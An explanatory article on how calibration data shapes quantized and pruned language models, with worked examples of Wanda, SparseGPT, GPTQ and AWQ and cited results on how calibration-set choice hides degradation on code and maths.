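# Compressed language models on unseen data: what calibration accuracy predicts and how to test for hidden degradation

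## How models are compressed and what calibration data does

Model compression changes a trained neural network so that it needs less memory or computation while keeping as much of its ability as possible. For large language models, the two main techniques are quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, and pruning, which removes some of them. Most current methods of either kind run a small sample of text, called the calibration set, through the model to find out which numbers matter most. People then judge the compressed model by a few standard scores, which may not hold for the text the model processes in use.

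### Weights, activations and layers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this mostly by multiplying incoming numbers by stored numbers, called weights, adding up the results, and passing the sums on. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) starts with the smallest possible case, in which an input of 2.0 multiplied by a weight of 0.5 gives 1.0. A layer does thousands of these multiplications in parallel, and a model has dozens of layers.

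A model's weights stay fixed after training, and anyone with the model file can inspect them. Activations, the numbers that flow from layer to layer, change with every prompt, so finding their typical values requires running the model on some text, which the calibration set supplies.

The weights take up most of the memory. Rose gives the example of Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose 80 billion weights fill 159.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

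### Quantization

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit quantization maps every weight to one of 16 points on a grid. *any4* (Elhoushi and Johnson, 2025) describes the plain procedure as scaling followed by rounding. The software takes a group of neighbouring weights, commonly 128, and finds the largest absolute value among them. It divides that value by the largest integer on the grid to get the step size for the whole group.

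On a grid from −8 to 7, a group whose largest weight is 0.014 has a step of 0.014 / 7 = 0.002. A weight of 0.0093 in that group equals 4.65 steps, which rounds to 5, so the compressed model uses 0.010 instead. A weight of 0.0007 equals 0.35 steps and rounds to zero. Outliers increase these errors by making the step larger. If the largest weight in the group were 0.14, the step would be 0.02, and 0.0093 would also round to zero.

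Each group also needs its own scale and offset, which add a quarter of a bit per weight. At 4.25 bits per weight, Rose's 159-gigabyte model would need about 42 gigabytes.

This procedure, round-to-nearest, uses no text. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does. It rounds a layer's weights column by column, and after each column it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error on the calibration text. The paper measures the benefit by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. On Wikipedia text, the 175-billion-parameter OPT model had a perplexity of 8.34 before compression. At 4 bits, it had 8.37 with GPTQ and 10.54 with round-to-nearest. At 3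 bits, it had 8.68 with GPTQ, while round-to-nearest ruined the model, raising its perplexity to about 7,300.

AWQ and SmoothQuant instead use the sample to set scaling factors, according to *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a comparison of compression methods on financial tasks. Some schemes also quantize the activations, and if they fix the activation scale in advance, they need sample text to set it too, according to *Choosing your dataset*, a guide from vLLM, a widely used open-source project for serving models.

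### Pruning

Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes them. The share of weights set to zero is the model's sparsity. In unstructured pruning the zeros may fall anywhere, and the simplest rule removes the smallest weights. Wanda, a popular method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the magnitude of the activations that reach it on the calibration text, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. If a weight of 0.5 has inputs of magnitude 0.1, it scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 with inputs of magnitude 2 scores 0.2. Wanda would remove the larger weight first because it contributes less on this text. SparseGPT, the usual alternative, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those removed.

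Zeros scattered among a model's weights save little time on ordinary hardware. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) therefore uses the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, giving 50% sparsity. Graphics processors can exploit this regularity to run the model faster.

Mixture-of-experts models can be pruned more coarsely, by deleting whole experts. Experts are separate sub-networks within a layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes one such model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 512 routed experts per layer. It uses only 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters on any one token, but all 125 billion must be held in memory, so whoever runs the model has good reason to remove experts. The procedure in *Router Sensitivity Under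 Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) ranks the experts in each layer, deletes the lowest-ranked ones together with their rows in the router, and lets the router choose among the rest.

Ranking the experts is the hard part, and most methods also use a calibration set for this. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) scored each expert by multiplying the router's weight for it by the size of its output, then averaging over the tokens routed to it. They removed 25% or 50% of the experts. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the subset of experts that best reproduced the layer's original output on the calibration set.

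### What is in a calibration set

For calibration, Frantar and colleagues used 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens from C4, a large collection of text from crawled websites. Williams and Aletras followed this method, and *Frequency Matters* (2026) still uses 128 samples of 2,048 tokens as its standard setting and random sampling as its baseline. The samples total 262,144 tokens, a tiny fraction of a model's training data.

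Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) explain in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* that calibration data should resemble the model's training data, but most developers no longer release theirs, so web text from C4 serves as a stand-in. The paper proposes having the model write its own calibration text instead. Practice has also moved towards chat data. For example, vLLM suggests starting with 128 to 256 samples from UltraChat, a set of conversations.

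Whether a larger calibration sample helps depends on the method. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) reports that the C4 perplexity of a pruned 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 21.1 with 32 sequences to 19.5 with 128, but only to 19.1 with 256. Salim and colleagues found no consistent gain from more data when they pruned experts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Lasby and colleagues nevertheless used 1,024 sequences for most models and over 12,000 for the largest, far more than the old default.

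None of this text carries labels. Nobody has marked a right answer in it, and the software has no way to count correct ones.

### Three things "accuracy on the calibration data" can mean

Since the sample has no right answers, a claim that a compressed model is accurate on its calibration data needs translating.

Calibration accuracy may refer to low reconstruction error, meaning that each compressed layer gives nearly the same output as the original layer on the calibration sample. Many compression methods directly minimize this error, so a low value shows that the method worked as intended. The error measures differences between values inside the network, which users never see.

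Calibration accuracy may mean low perplexity on text similar to the calibration data. Careful authors calibrate and test on different documents, but the kind of text can still be the same. *QK-Wanda* (2026) calibrates on the training part of C4 and measures perplexity on the validation part. Frantar and colleagues conceded in a note to their C4 results that such a test is "not fully zero-shot", meaning that the method had already had some exposure to the material. Hobbyists can also test on similar text without noticing. The instructions for llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, give the training part of a Wikipedia collection as an example of calibration text. Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a guide for users of the Qwen models, measures perplexity on the test part of the same collection.

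Calibration accuracy may also mean accuracy on a benchmark whose training questions supplied the calibration sample. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) calibrated some of their models on training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and scored them on GSM8K's test problems, among other tasks. The compression software never saw the test problems, so the score measures real accuracy. But those problems closely resemble the sample, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the model does at, for example, programming. Such a match can matter a lot. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that calibrating on code instead of C4 raised a pruned model's score on a coding benchmark by 60%.

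The word "calibration" has another, unrelated use in machine learning. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated certainty matches how often it is right, whether or not the model has been compressed. If a model is well calibrated in this sense, answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time.

### Data for compressing, choosing and testing

Data can leak into a result even when the compression software never processes it. For example, if an engineer makes ten compressed versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, the benchmark data has influenced which version was chosen.

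Williams and Aletras drew ten calibration sets from the same source, C4, and used each to prune the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Accuracy on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, ranged from 52.7% to 61.7% depending on the calibration set. The 61.7% score of the best model partly reflects luck, so some of its advantage would probably disappear on new questions.

A held-out dataset is test data that nobody used to compress the model or to choose between compressed versions. Xu and colleagues built a strict held-out suite of benchmarks that shares no task with their calibration data or main evaluation. The same public benchmark can be held out for one compressed model but not for another, depending on each model's history, and the file itself seldom shows which.

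### How benchmarks turn answers into scores

In most multiple-choice tests, as Lasby and colleagues explain, the test software gives the model the question with each option in turn and counts the option the model finds most probable as its answer, without having the model write anything. In tests with generated answers, the model writes out a solution, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. Salim and colleagues scored GSM8K this way with strict matching, which can mark a correct solution wrong if its format is unexpected. For coding benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP, the grader runs the model's program against a set of tests and reports the share of problems passed.

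These procedures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Picking out a likely answer is evidently much easier for a model than writing several paragraphs. Lasby and colleagues halved the number of experts in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways. HC-SMoE, which merges similar experts instead of deleting any, produced the best multiple-choice average of all the halved versions, 54.2% against 72.1% for the original. But the merged model's score on a creative-writing benchmark fell to 0.008, from 0.811 for the original. Their own pruning method averaged 50.3% on multiple choice but scored 0.718 on creative writing.

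Researchers often report retention, the compressed model's score on a task divided by the score of the original, uncompressed model (the baseline). A drop from 80% to 72% correct is a retention of 90%. Retention makes tasks of different difficulty comparable, but on multiple-choice tests it overstates how much ability a badly damaged model has kept, because guessing earns points. For example, Frantar and colleagues also tested the ruined 3-bit OPT model on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. It got 51.25% right, against 81.07% for the original, which is a retention of 63% even though guessing alone would get about 50% right. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, the same model got nothing right.

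### The question for someone who uses a compressed model

Many people download compressed models instead of compressing them themselves. For example, vLLM's compression project links to versions of Google's Gemma 4 in the 8-bit format FP8 and the 4-bit format NVFP4. NVFP4 needs calibration data to set its activation scales, and the downloader may not know what text was used. The published evidence of quality is often limited too. According to llama.cpp's documentation, users generally measure quality loss by perplexity or by KL divergence, which compares the compressed model's next-token probabilities with the original's. Both measure the model's predictions on a chosen text.

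The downloader wants to know whether a compressed model that does well on its calibration sample, or on one familiar benchmark, will do as well on data that nobody used to tune or check it. A hospital that summarises notes in Portuguese or a firm that generates database queries may be working with text that looks nothing like C4. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on C4 and then tested on code, accuracy collapsed, and several of the compressed models could no longer produce coherent output.

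## Why a good fit on calibration data can fail on other inputs

A typical compression method estimates damage on the calibration text and looks for the change that does the least. Removing weights that hardly matter for this text, or rounding them imprecisely, therefore appears to do little harm. If the text contains no code, the method can badly damage the weights that code depends on while its measured error stays low.

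### The layer-wise objective

Most methods compress one layer at a time, because working on the whole model at once takes too much memory. Let W be the layer's table of weights. Let X hold the inputs that reach the layer when the calibration text runs through the model, with one column per token. The method looks for compressed weights W′ that minimize

‖WX − W′X‖²

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original layer's outputs and those of the compressed layer, whose weights are W′, summed over all outputs and calibration tokens. *GPTQ* (Frantar et al.) uses this objective for quantization, where W′ may only take values on the quantization grid. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) uses it for pruning, where a fixed share of W′ must be zero. Jointly choosing the best weights to set to zero and the best values for the rest is computationally intractable for large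 layers, so practical methods approximate the solution.

The calibration text affects the objective only through the matrix XXᵀ, as multiplying out the objective shows. This matrix has one row and one column for each input to the layer. Its diagonal entries measure how large each input was over the whole sample, and the other entries measure how much each pair of inputs rose and fell together. If an input stays near zero throughout the calibration text, all entries in its row and column are near zero, so changing the weights that multiply it barely affects the objective.

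### A layer with two weights

Suppose a layer computes y = 1.0x₁ + 1.5x₂. The calibration text produces three input pairs (x₁, x₂): (2, 0.1), (3, −0.1) and (1, 0). The task is to remove one of the two weights.

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines Wanda's score for a weight w as |w| · ‖x‖. The norm of the weight's input, ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over all calibration tokens. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output. Suppose two such weights have magnitudes 1.0 and 1.5, and over three calibration tokens their inputs have magnitudes 2, 3, 1 and 0.1, 0.1, 0, respectively. The first weight scores 1.0 × √(4 + 9 + 1) ≈ 3.74, and the second scores 1.5 × √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0) ≈ 0.21. Wanda therefore removes the second weight, although it is larger.

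| Input | Original output | Output after pruning | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1), calibration | 2.15 | 2.00 | 0.0225 |
| (3, −0.1), calibration | 2.85 | 3.00 | 0.0225 |
| (1, 0), calibration | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.5, 2), new | 3.50 | 0.50 | 9 |

The mean squared error is 0.015 on the sample and 9 on the new input, which is 600 times as much.

Wanda's ranking was correct for the calibration sample. Squaring a weight's score and dividing by the number of tokens gives exactly the mean squared error that removing the weight causes on that sample. This is 14 / 3, or about 4.67, for the first weight and 0.045 / 3 = 0.015 for the second. On the new input the ranking reverses, and removing the first weight would have caused a squared error of only 0.25.

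Error on the calibration data understates error on other inputs partly because the method chose the weight whose removal gave the lowest calibration error. Removing some weights appears to add little error only because of which documents happened to be in the sample, and a method that minimises calibration error will favour those weights. A larger sample from the same source reduces this bias but doesn't help when the kind of text changes. If Wanda had a thousand more calibration inputs with x₂ near zero, it would still remove the same weight, and the error on (0.5, 2) would still be 9.

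### Rewriting the weights that remain

When SparseGPT removes weight m, it adds this correction to the surviving weights:

δ = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) · H⁻¹₍:,ₘ₎, where H = XXᵀ

The last factor is column m of the inverse of H. GPTQ uses the same formula with the rounding error in place of wₘ. The remaining weights compensate for the part of the lost contribution that their own inputs could predict on the calibration text.

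In the example, the products of x₁ and x₂ over the three calibration inputs add up to 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = −0.1. The formula changes the first weight by 1.5 × (−0.1) / 14, or about −0.011, to 0.989. The error on the sample falls from 0.015 to 0.0145, while the error on the new input rises from 9 to 9.03. The update adjusts the weight to fit a slight negative relation between the two inputs, which might be an accident of the tiny sample.

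The effect is much larger when x₁ and x₂ are strongly related. Suppose the calibration inputs were (2, 1) and (4, 2), where x₂ is always half of x₁. After removing the second weight, the update raises the first to 1.75 and reproduces both outputs exactly. If x₂ is half of x₁ on all text, the adjusted layer will always match the original. But on the input (2, −1), where the original output is 0.5, the adjusted layer gives 3.5, a squared error of 9. Without the adjustment, the output would have been 2, a squared error of 2.25.

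Methods that rewrite weights can overfit more because they rely on many more estimates. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, Wanda needs 4,096 norms, while XXᵀ has over eight million distinct entries. When Sun and colleagues pruned half the weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Wanda still reached a perplexity of 7.66 on Wikipedia text with a single calibration sequence, compared with 7.26 with the usual 128. SparseGPT did much worse with so few sequences. They suggest that norms are easier to estimate than the inverse matrix SparseGPT uses. Frantar and colleagues add 1% of the average diagonal value to each diagonal entry of GPTQ's matrix to keep the inversion stable, which also slightly limits the corrections.

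A method that overfits more to its calibration data can still produce the better model. When Sun and colleagues added a weight update to Wanda, perplexity barely changed at 50% sparsity (7.32 with the update, 7.26 without) but fell from 84.50 to 29.65 at 70%. They calibrated on C4 and tested on Wikipedia, so the benefit carried over to another source. When Williams and colleagues calibrated on random tokens instead of C4, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 7.5 points of average accuracy under SparseGPT and 4.3 under Wanda, but the model pruned with SparseGPT was still more accurate.

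### Quantization guided by the size of inputs

AWQ uses calibration text to find the weights that most need protection from rounding. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested how to identify these weights. Rounding the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 0.1% of the channels at 16 bits, a channel being all the weights that multiply the same input. Keeping the channels with the largest weights lowered perplexity only to 23.41, while keeping those with the largest inputs lowered it to 11.58.

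Hardware handles a mix of 3-bit and 16-bit weights poorly, so AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a factor s before rounding and divides their inputs by s. With a grid step of 0.002, for example, a weight of 0.0007 rounds to zero. Doubling it gives 0.0014, which rounds up to 0.002. Halving the input then makes the effective weight 0.001, so the error drops from 0.0007 to 0.0003. If s is too large, a scaled weight can become the largest in its group, which increases the grid step for the rest of the group. Doubling the top 1% of channels in the OPT model gave a perplexity of 11.92, but quadrupling them gave 12.36.

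AWQ sets each channel's factor to the average size of its input raised to a power α. It tries values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the lowest layer-wise error on the calibration sample. The scaling step takes only one average per channel and one exponent from the calibration text. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ's reconstruction can overfit the calibration set, and that AWQ avoids this because it measures so little. AWQ still minimizes error on the calibration sample, but it has little room to fit chance features of the sample because it adjusts only one number.

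The importance matrix in llama.cpp is simpler still. The command in Qwen's guide runs a calibration text through the uncompressed model and saves the sum of squared values for each input to a layer. When the weights are later rounded, each squared rounding error is multiplied by the corresponding sum, so errors count for more on inputs with large activations. These sums form only the diagonal of XXᵀ and omit how inputs vary together. EAddario (2025), a llama.cpp contributor, conceded in a developer discussion that the average squared activation is a less accurate guide to a layer's importance than covariance, but judged it a reasonable proxy given how the quantizer uses the scores.

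In the two-weight layer, the sums are 14 and 0.02, so a rounding error in the first weight counts 700 times as much as an equal error in the second. On the input (0.5, 2), an error in the first weight should count only one-sixteenth as much as an equal error in the second.

### How errors build up across layers

Frantar and Alistarh describe the finished model as individually compressed layers "stitched together", and each layer passes its errors to the next. Suppose each of 32 layers passes on the error it receives and adds 1% of its own. The final output is then off by about 6% if the errors point in unrelated directions, and by 32% if they all point in the same direction. If unfamiliar text triples the error each layer adds, both totals triple.

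Wanda and SparseGPT work through the layers in order, and each layer's calibration inputs come from the already pruned layers before it. Later layers are therefore fitted to the distortions that earlier layers produce on the calibration text. On other text, the earlier layers may produce different distortions, which the later layers were not fitted to.

### Lower reconstruction error, worse language modelling

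Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models*, tried to stop this build-up and found that success on the calibration data could go too far. They pruned half the weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, then adjusted the remaining weights on 256 sequences from C4. Starting from layer-by-layer fitting, they added three refinements:

- **Whole blocks:** they fitted all the layers of a block together. A block is the repeating unit of layers from which a language model is built.
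- **Original inputs:** they fed each block the inputs it would receive in the unpruned model, so that it no longer learned from distorted ones.
- **Overlapping pairs:** they fitted neighbouring blocks in pairs, with each block belonging to two pairs.

The perplexities below are averages over three text collections, and the accuracies over seven tasks. The unpruned model had a perplexity of 7.71 and an accuracy of 60.0%.

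| Fitting method | Wanda: calibration error | Wanda: perplexity | Wanda: accuracy | SparseGPT: calibration error | SparseGPT: perplexity | SparseGPT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | 3.56 | 9.77 | 54.2% | 2.86 | 9.67 | 55.5% |
| Whole blocks | 1.33 | 9.02 | 55.1% | 1.24 | 9.06 | 54.8% |
| + original inputs | 0.51 | 8.83 | 56.2% | 0.48 | 8.86 | 54.9% |
| + overlapping pairs | 0.38 | 9.18 | 55.9% | 0.37 | 8.99 | 55.1% |

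The first two refinements lowered both calibration error and perplexity. The overlapping pairs lowered calibration error again but raised perplexity. At this step, the Wanda-pruned model's reconstruction error rose from 2.23 to 2.48 on Wikipedia text and from 1.98 to 2.31 on C4 documents outside the calibration sample. The calibration text also came from C4, so a change of source cannot explain the second rise. The model had overfitted to the particular 256 sequences. Even before the last step, its error on unseen C4 text was almost four times its error on the calibration sample.

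The evidence on task accuracy is weaker. With SparseGPT, the three refinements together removed 87% of the calibration error, yet accuracy fell from 55.5% to 55.1%. A difference this small may be noise, but the much better fit clearly did not improve accuracy. Shin and colleagues suspect that SparseGPT had already optimized the weights so heavily that further fitting could not help. A more general reason may be that reconstruction error counts all deviations in a layer's output equally, whether or not they would change the model's answer.

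Model size also seems to matter. In OPT-125M, which has about one-fiftieth as many weights, the overlapping pairs lowered the reconstruction error on unseen text as well. Shin and colleagues suggest that larger models overfit more easily given the same amount of calibration data.

They propose having the unpruned model generate extra calibration text. They started each passage with a random token, had the model add the most likely next token four times, and sampled the rest. In most cases, adding more of this text reduced both perplexity and reconstruction error on unseen text. The model can generate as much text as needed, and the text should resemble its training data. But some passages were program code, which the researchers thought poorly suited to calibrating for English. Fitting on more text also takes more computation.

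The experiment changed both the amount of calibration text and its source, so it does not separate the two effects. Williams and colleagues later held the amount at 128 sequences. With SparseGPT, self-generated text gave higher average accuracy than C4 on Microsoft's Phi-2 (56.4% against 54.3%) but lower accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B (53.8% against 54.8%). Part of the earlier gain may therefore have come from using more text.

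### Choosing versions by their benchmark scores

The highest score among many compressed versions can be several points too high because of luck. Suppose ten versions would each answer 60% of all possible questions correctly. On a benchmark of 400 questions, the standard error of a score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the best of ten would average nearly 64%, and the best of a hundred about 66%. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows as more versions are tried.

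Compression has many settings to try, including the calibration source, the random sample, its length and the group size. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compressed with AWQ scored 46.4% on code with 16 calibration samples and 38.7% with 128. An engineer tuning for that score would pick 16. The score alone doesn't show whether 16 samples are better for code in general or whether that compressed model happened to suit those test problems.

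Correcting this bias requires new test questions or settings fixed in advance; more calibration text does not correct it. Xu and colleagues fixed their settings in advance when they selected self-generated calibration text by its perplexity. They set the accepted range for each type of text before any pruning and did not adjust it after seeing how the pruned models scored. For maths problems, for example, they kept text with a perplexity between 2 and 4. But they designed the calibration set around the four kinds of ability that their main tests measured, so their separate held-out suite is the better guide to unplanned uses.

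### When the fit carries over

A good fit is more likely to hold on new text if the calibration sample activated the same layer inputs. In the two-weight layer, adding (0.5, 2) to the sample once raises the second weight's score to 3.01, but the first still scores 3.77, so Wanda still removes the second. Adding it twice brings the scores to 4.25 and 3.81, and Wanda removes the first. The squared error on (0.5, 2) falls from 9 to 0.25, but the mean error on the original three inputs rises from 0.015 to 4.67. Broader calibration text moves some of the damage to other inputs, because at this sparsity Wanda must remove one of the two weights.

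He and colleagues conclude that calibration data should produce activations that are varied and typical of the intended use. Their selection method runs candidate texts through the model, groups them by the activations they cause, and takes the most central text from each group. For the Llama model pruned with SparseGPT, this raised commonsense accuracy from 42.7% with random C4 text to 44.2%. *Frequency Matters* gets similar results without running the model, by repeatedly choosing the text that adds the most new words.

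Mild compression also helps, because it limits how far any weight can move. If the two-weight layer is rounded to 4 bits instead of pruned, the grid step is 1.5 / 7 ≈ 0.214, so the second weight stays at 1.5 and the first becomes 1.071. The mean squared error on the calibration sample is 0.024, compared with 0.015 for pruning, so an engineer who compared the two versions by calibration error would choose the pruned one. But on the input (0.5, 2), the squared error is about 0.001 for rounding and 9 for pruning. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, whatever the calibration text contains, while pruning removed a weight of 1.5 entirely.

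Real models also depend less on the choice of calibration text when pruning is light. *Frequency Matters* used Wanda to remove 25% of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with calibration text from five domains. Average accuracy stayed between 62.3% and 63.1%, compared with 63.4% for the original model. Xu and colleagues found that calibrating on a mixed set instead of C4 raised average retention by 4.6 points at 30% sparsity and by 18.8 points at 60%.

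Methods that take few statistics from the calibration text are less affected by which samples it happens to contain. Sun and colleagues point to earlier work showing that, in models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a small set of activations is about 100 times larger than the rest and tends to occupy fixed positions. If the same inputs are large on most kinds of text, these methods need only a short sample to find them. A short sample is less reliable for finding inputs that matter only for a particular language or task. Wanda uses very few statistics but still removed the wrong weight for the input (0.5, 2), because x₂ was close to zero in the calibration text.

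## Pruned models tested across datasets

Real language models fail in the same way as the two-weight layer. In the most direct experiment so far, Xu and colleagues pruned the same models using many calibration texts and tested every version on four kinds of task. One version, calibrated on the usual web text, answered commonsense questions about as well as the others but had lost almost all its ability to write programs.

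### The same model with different calibration texts

Xu and colleagues worked mainly with Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They removed 30%, 40%, 50% or 60% of the weights with Wanda or SparseGPT and did not retrain the models. The calibration text came from 15 public collections, from mixtures of them, or from the model itself, and always consisted of 128 sequences, the standard amount. They averaged their results over eight random seeds.

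The nine benchmark scores fall into four groups. General tasks involve predicting the last word of a passage or answering a trivia question. Commonsense tasks are multiple-choice questions about everyday physics and school science. Code tasks involve writing short programs, and maths tasks range from grade-school to competition problems. The table gives percentage retention for LLaMA after SparseGPT removed 60% of its weights. The total is the unweighted average of the four groups.

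| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| Wikipedia | 56.4 | 82.0 | 7.1 | 18.6 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 50.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| MetaMath (maths) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Code-heavy mixture | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 | 55.9 |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

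Of these texts, C4 gave the best results on general tasks and the worst on code and maths. MetaMath, a large set of maths problems, gave the best results on maths and the worst on general tasks. The balanced mixture took a quarter of its sequences from each of four pools, one for each kind of ability. It came close to C4 on general tasks and preserved over half of the model's coding ability.

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, since the standard deviation across seeds never exceeded 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues also removed individual pools from the balanced mixture. When they replaced the code pool with more data from the other three, code retention fell from 52.3% to 19.9%. Dropping the maths pool cut maths retention from 37.8% to 18.6%. In both cases the other three groups also fell slightly, so including the code and maths sequences had not hurt them.

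It is less clear why maths problems protect coding ability better than web text does. Across the 15 collections, text that the original model predicted easily, such as maths and code, tended to preserve maths and coding ability, while harder text tended to preserve general ability. This pattern was not significant after Xu and colleagues corrected for testing 48 correlations. The only correlation that remained significant linked repetitive calibration text to poor general retention under Wanda.

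### What a commonsense average hides

Across the four models calibrated on C4, GSM8K, MetaMath and the balanced mixture, average accuracy on the two commonsense benchmarks varied by 2.85 percentage points, while code retention varied by 51.9 points. An evaluator who looked only at commonsense accuracy would conclude that the calibration text hardly matters.

Commonsense scores are also the last to fall as more weights are pruned. The next table shows results for LLaMA pruned with Wanda, using C4 as calibration data. The last row is for the hardware-friendly 2:4 pattern.

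| Weights removed | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2 | 98.9 | 101.2 | 103.7 |
| 30% | 97.8 | 98.0 | 92.9 | 88.4 |
| 40% | 91.1 | 96.5 | 77.7 | 64.7 |
| 50% | 77.4 | 91.7 | 43.4 | 32.3 |
| 60% | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| 50%, 2:4 pattern | 39.8 | 78.7 | 3.3 | 13.4 |

At 50% sparsity, the model kept 92% of its commonsense score but less than a third of its maths score. Part of this difference comes from guessing, which would yield roughly half of the original commonsense score but almost nothing on tests that require a written solution.

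Averaging over more abilities helps, but losses in one can still offset gains in another. With Wanda at 60% sparsity, the versions calibrated on C4, Wikipedia, GSM8K and MetaMath all have overall scores between 34.0% and 34.9%, yet they differ by up to about 7 points on general tasks, 7 on code and 6 on maths. Within a single benchmark, new wrong answers can also offset new right ones.

### How much the pruning method and the sparsity matter

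SparseGPT depends on its calibration text much more than Wanda does. The table gives the lowest and highest totals for LLaMA across the six calibration texts above and a maths-heavy mixture.

| Weights removed | SparseGPT: lowest to highest | Range | Wanda: lowest to highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93.3 to 97.9 | 4.6 | 93.3 to 95.4 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 81.7 to 91.3 | 9.6 | 82.5 to 85.3 | 2.9 |
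| 50% | 62.1 to 79.3 | 17.2 | 61.2 to 66.4 | 5.2 |
| 60% | 40.0 to 58.8 | 18.8 | 34.0 to 37.8 | 3.8 |

With self-generated calibration texts included, Wanda's range at 60% widens to 4.4 points, less than a quarter of SparseGPT's. Wanda has little room to vary at that level, because every version lost more than 80% of its code and maths scores. But at 50%, where much more ability survives, SparseGPT's range is over three times as wide as Wanda's. This fits the difference between the two methods, since SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest. Xu and colleagues point out that the wider range does not prove this explanation, and that proving it would need an experiment that separates the two steps.

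Wanda's steadiness is not a reason to prefer it, because at 60% sparsity its best version of LLaMA kept slightly less performance than SparseGPT's worst. Qwen was more sensitive to the calibration data under both methods. The balanced mixture beat C4 by 23.9 points with SparseGPT and 13.9 with Wanda.

A larger model loses less but still degrades. Xu and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. The pruned model kept 30% of its coding ability when C4 was the calibration data and 69% when the balanced mixture was.

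### Does the main score predict the held-out score?

Xu and colleagues also scored their 60%-sparse models on their held-out suite. They report totals on both sets of tests for six calibration strategies on both models, all pruned with SparseGPT, so readers can check directly whether a version that does well on one set also does well on the other.

Three of the six strategies use text that the model wrote itself. Williams and colleagues proposed Self-Cal, and another research group developed SGS, a filtered variant. In IGSP, proposed by Xu and colleagues, the model writes separate pools of text for the four kinds of ability.

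| Calibration text | LLaMA: main | LLaMA: held-out | Qwen: main | Qwen: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced mixture | 58.78 | 64.40 | 74.00 | 72.34 |
| IGSP | 57.08 | 61.42 | 75.79 | 74.00 |
| MetaMath | 50.02 | 56.56 | 65.34 | 64.46 |
| Self-Cal | 46.67 | 52.45 | 64.82 | 66.84 |
| SGS | 44.29 | 52.47 | 64.91 | 67.88 |
| C4 | 39.99 | 44.37 | 50.11 | 56.11 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a strategy's two ranks and n is the number of strategies, the formula is

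ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

On LLaMA, only Self-Cal and SGS swap places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94. On Qwen, MetaMath drops from third to fifth, and SGS and Self-Cal each move up one, so Σd² = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and ρ ≈ 0.83. If the held-out order were random, a correlation of 0.83 or more would occur about 3% of the time.

A broad total ranked the versions well, although there were only six strategies and some were easy to tell apart. The two sets that deliberately cover all four abilities came top on both suites, and C4 came last. The total was a poorer guide to the middle three, whose scores were close. On Qwen's main suite they were within about half a point of each other, with MetaMath just ahead, but on the held-out suite MetaMath trailed SGS by 3.4 points.

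Xu and colleagues describe the agreement on LLaMA as moderate, reporting a Kendall's τ of 0.64. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The six LLaMA totals in the table give a τ of 0.87, so the reported figure presumably covers more strategies.

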